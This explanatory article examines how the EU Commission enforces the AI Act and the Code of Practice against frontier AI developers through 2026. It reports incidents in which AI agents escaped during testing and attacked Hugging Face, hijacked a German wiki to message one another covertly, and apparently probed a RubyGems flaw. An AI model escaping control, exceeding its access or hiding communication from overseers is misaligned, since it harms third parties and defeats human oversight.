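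The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission did not name the recipients of its information requests, and accounts differ. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. A Chinese legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients.

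By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that officials judged these insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

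On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc reported a spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

### How far up the ladder has the Commission gone?

The AI Act gives the Commission increasingly severe powers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

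Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a questionnaire alone is not enough. Cornelißen notes that the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, where the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. For example, a developer might promise to keep models under test off the internet.

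Fines under Article 101 are the most severe financial penalty, but the Commission does not have to take every earlier step before imposing them. It can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request, or for refusing access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already face some risk of fines over the answers they gave this autumn.

| Step | Legal basis | Publicly known action by 6 December 2026 |
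|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | None needed | Talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July; both volunteered documents |
| Information request | Article 91 | More than 30 companies from 24 August; OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, with further questions in November |
| Model evaluation | Article 92 | None announced |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | None announced |
| Fine | Article 101 | None announced; formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly in preparation |

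These four articles do not set out a formal investigation as a separate step. If the Commission opened one, it would probably be considering whether to find an infringement. It must make that finding before it can fine a developer for breaching Article 55.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It is unclear whether this counts as enforcement. The Commission does not appear to have called it an Article 92 evaluation, so the companies may have given access voluntarily.

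The Commission's statements have also been tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

### Did the Code's incident reporting work?

After first reporting a serious incident, signatories must send the AI Office updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Three incidents at OpenAI tested these rules.

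OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. However, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If he is right, officials received OpenAI's report only after the attack was public.

In the second case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission later confirmed the filing but would not say when OpenAI made it. The date matters because Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it.

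The third case concerns RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. A week later, a Commission spokesperson said the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article also says OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, but the Commission's confirmation to Reuters that it did seems the better evidence.

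The Act may not have required any of these reports. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission says that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

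The Code helps here because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Even if the Act's definition was unclear, a signatory that stayed silent about an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to explain why it had ignored its own commitment. The Code helps much less with the wiki incident, which OpenAI treated as misalignment, meaning that its models behaved in ways nobody intended. No one has shown measurable harm, so the incident fits none of the Code's categories cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains.

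Reporting therefore worked at least partly for the most serious known incident and poorly for the other two. The deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they do little about incidents that its own monitoring misses, although signatories must also watch outside sources such as media reports and research papers. OpenAI could hardly have missed the RubyGems claims after 11 September, but it could still argue that no report was needed because it had not confirmed the attack.

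### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased internal research model. The company could therefore argue that the Act did not apply to the model.

OpenAI could cite the research exemption in Article 2(8). It could also cite the Act's definition of a provider, as the commentary on Huxiu explains. A company becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. On this reading, a company that never releases a model is not its provider and has no duty to report what the model does.

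The Commission still holds that the duties start with pre-training, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. A duty that began only at release would come too late for many of those risks. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out and starts operating in the real world.

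Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The Act's exclusion for research does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. An accidental escape does not fit this exception well, because the Act defines such tests as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data.

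OpenAI's textual argument appears stronger for a model that never reaches the market. The Commission's reading is more convincing for a model that the developer later releases, because otherwise a company could ignore the risks of training and start complying only at launch.

The Commission may have an easier route to enforcement in the Hugging Face case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models escaped, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, tests of it were no longer pre-release tests. Using a test version with weaker safeguards would not change this, because the Commission's guidelines would normally count it as the same model.

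Signatories to the Code, unlike non-signatories, have agreed to assess risks during training, so they would find it awkward to argue that nothing they did before release fell within the AI Office's remit. But signing the Code does not extend the Act to models the Act excludes.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers would achieve little, because ordering a model's withdrawal from the market has no effect if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut a model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

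### Has signing shielded anyone?

If signing the code protects companies, signatories should face fewer or milder enforcement actions than comparable non-signatories. Several developers have had similar incidents, which allows a rough comparison.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Reported incidents | Publicly known EU action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Hugging Face, RubyGems, the German wiki | Formal requests and further questions; investigation reportedly in preparation |
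| Anthropic | Whole Code | Access to three outside organisations | Formal requests and further questions; investigation reportedly in preparation |
| Google | Whole Code | Gemini accessed three companies' systems | Among the August recipients, according to Huxiu |
| Meta | No | Its Muse Spark model reached outside systems during an evaluation | None |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | None in the same press reports | None |

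The most visible enforcement is against two full signatories, while Meta, the best-known company that refused to sign, does not appear in any public report of a planned investigation. If signing gave companies strong protection, the pattern would be the opposite. The timing also does not suggest that the Commission is more patient with signatories. It opened proceedings against X, which had left the disinformation code, about four months after X's main duties under the Digital Services Act began. If it opens its AI investigations this month, it will have moved about as quickly against companies that stayed in the AI code.

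The comparison is still weak. Meta is the only real non-signatory in the table, since xAI has accepted the Code's safety commitments. The Commission has not published the list of its requests, so Meta may have received some that nobody has reported. OpenAI also seems to have had more incidents than Meta, and probably more serious ones, so officials might have started with OpenAI regardless of who had signed the Code. Google's position shows that signatories with similar incidents do not all attract the same public attention.

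The August requests may offer one hint that the Code has softened enforcement. If they went mainly to companies that were not in informal contact with the AI Office, cooperative developers may have avoided formal questions for a few weeks. Signatories are more likely to have that contact because they meet officials in the Signatory Taskforce. But a developer can talk to the AI Office without signing the Code, and the advantage did not last for OpenAI or Anthropic.

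The clearest benefit the Commission has announced is a possible reduction in fines, which will remain untested until it fines a company. If it then published the fine before and after any reduction for keeping to the Code, other developers could see how much signing might save them. Publishing the names of companies that received formal requests would also let people compare signatories with non-signatories, although the Commission might reasonably withhold the questions it asked.

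### Has the Code helped the Commission?

The Code might instead make enforcement easier by giving officials documents they would otherwise have to demand. If so, the Commission is probably relying on signatories' safety frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports. It has not published a decision or the text of its requests, so there is no direct evidence of which documents it has used.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. These subjects closely match commitments in the Code, which gives external evaluation much more prominence than Article 55 does. Officials may be using the Code as a checklist, even for companies that have not signed it. Regnier's comment on the wiki report, that a developer must be "quite precise and accurate"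 about its planned measures, suggests that someone is reading the incident reports critically.

However, officials judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient. In November the Commission was asking how the two companies had changed their risk assessments. An updated Model Report should explain those changes if the incidents had materially undermined the earlier assessment. The companies may not have sent such updates, or the updates may have lacked detail. The Code also does not require a Model Report for a research model that a developer never releases, so the AI Office may have had no report on the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

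Officials might have sent formal requests even if they already had good reports. A company can be fined for a misleading answer to an Article 91 request, so asking again puts more pressure on it to be accurate. The requests therefore do not show that the Code's documents have failed.

The Code may be more useful if the Commission opens formal investigations. Pandit recommends checking whether companies have kept their commitments. Officials could do this for OpenAI by comparing what happened against its own framework, but for Meta they would first have to establish which measures would be adequate.

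### Is the AI Office short of staff?

An understaffed regulator can look lenient even if it is not trying to protect anyone. Stan reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

As a rough illustration with invented workloads, if two officials spent three weeks on each of 30 replies, the work would take 180 person-weeks. That would occupy the whole unit for five weeks and leave nobody to test models. The true burden may be lighter, since lawyers elsewhere in the AI Office can read the replies on copyright, the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and ENISA's tests add some outside capacity.

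A staff shortage would slow action against every developer, whereas protection under the code would slow it only against signatories. So far the Commission has not publicly gone beyond asking companies questions, whether or not they signed, which fits a shortage better. It would also fit caution in the first months of a new power, especially when the Commission may have to defend its reading of the research exemption in court. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

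In November several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders, backed by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results, and to follow the information requests with every further enforcement step if necessary, including fines and removal from the market.

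The complaint is largely fair, because developers estimate their own compute, propose their own risk tiers and generally choose their own outside evaluators. An information request does not solve the problem, because the company simply makes another declaration in reply. The threat of a fine does, however, give it a better reason to be truthful.

Commission spokespeople said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. This is mostly right about the Commission's legal powers, apart from the dispute over unreleased models, but it does not answer the complaint about capacity. Officials could start by using Article 92 to repeat a few of the evaluations in the Model Report for one model already on the market and compare the results. A small team could probably do this, and publishing even a summary would help outsiders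 judge how far to trust the other reports.
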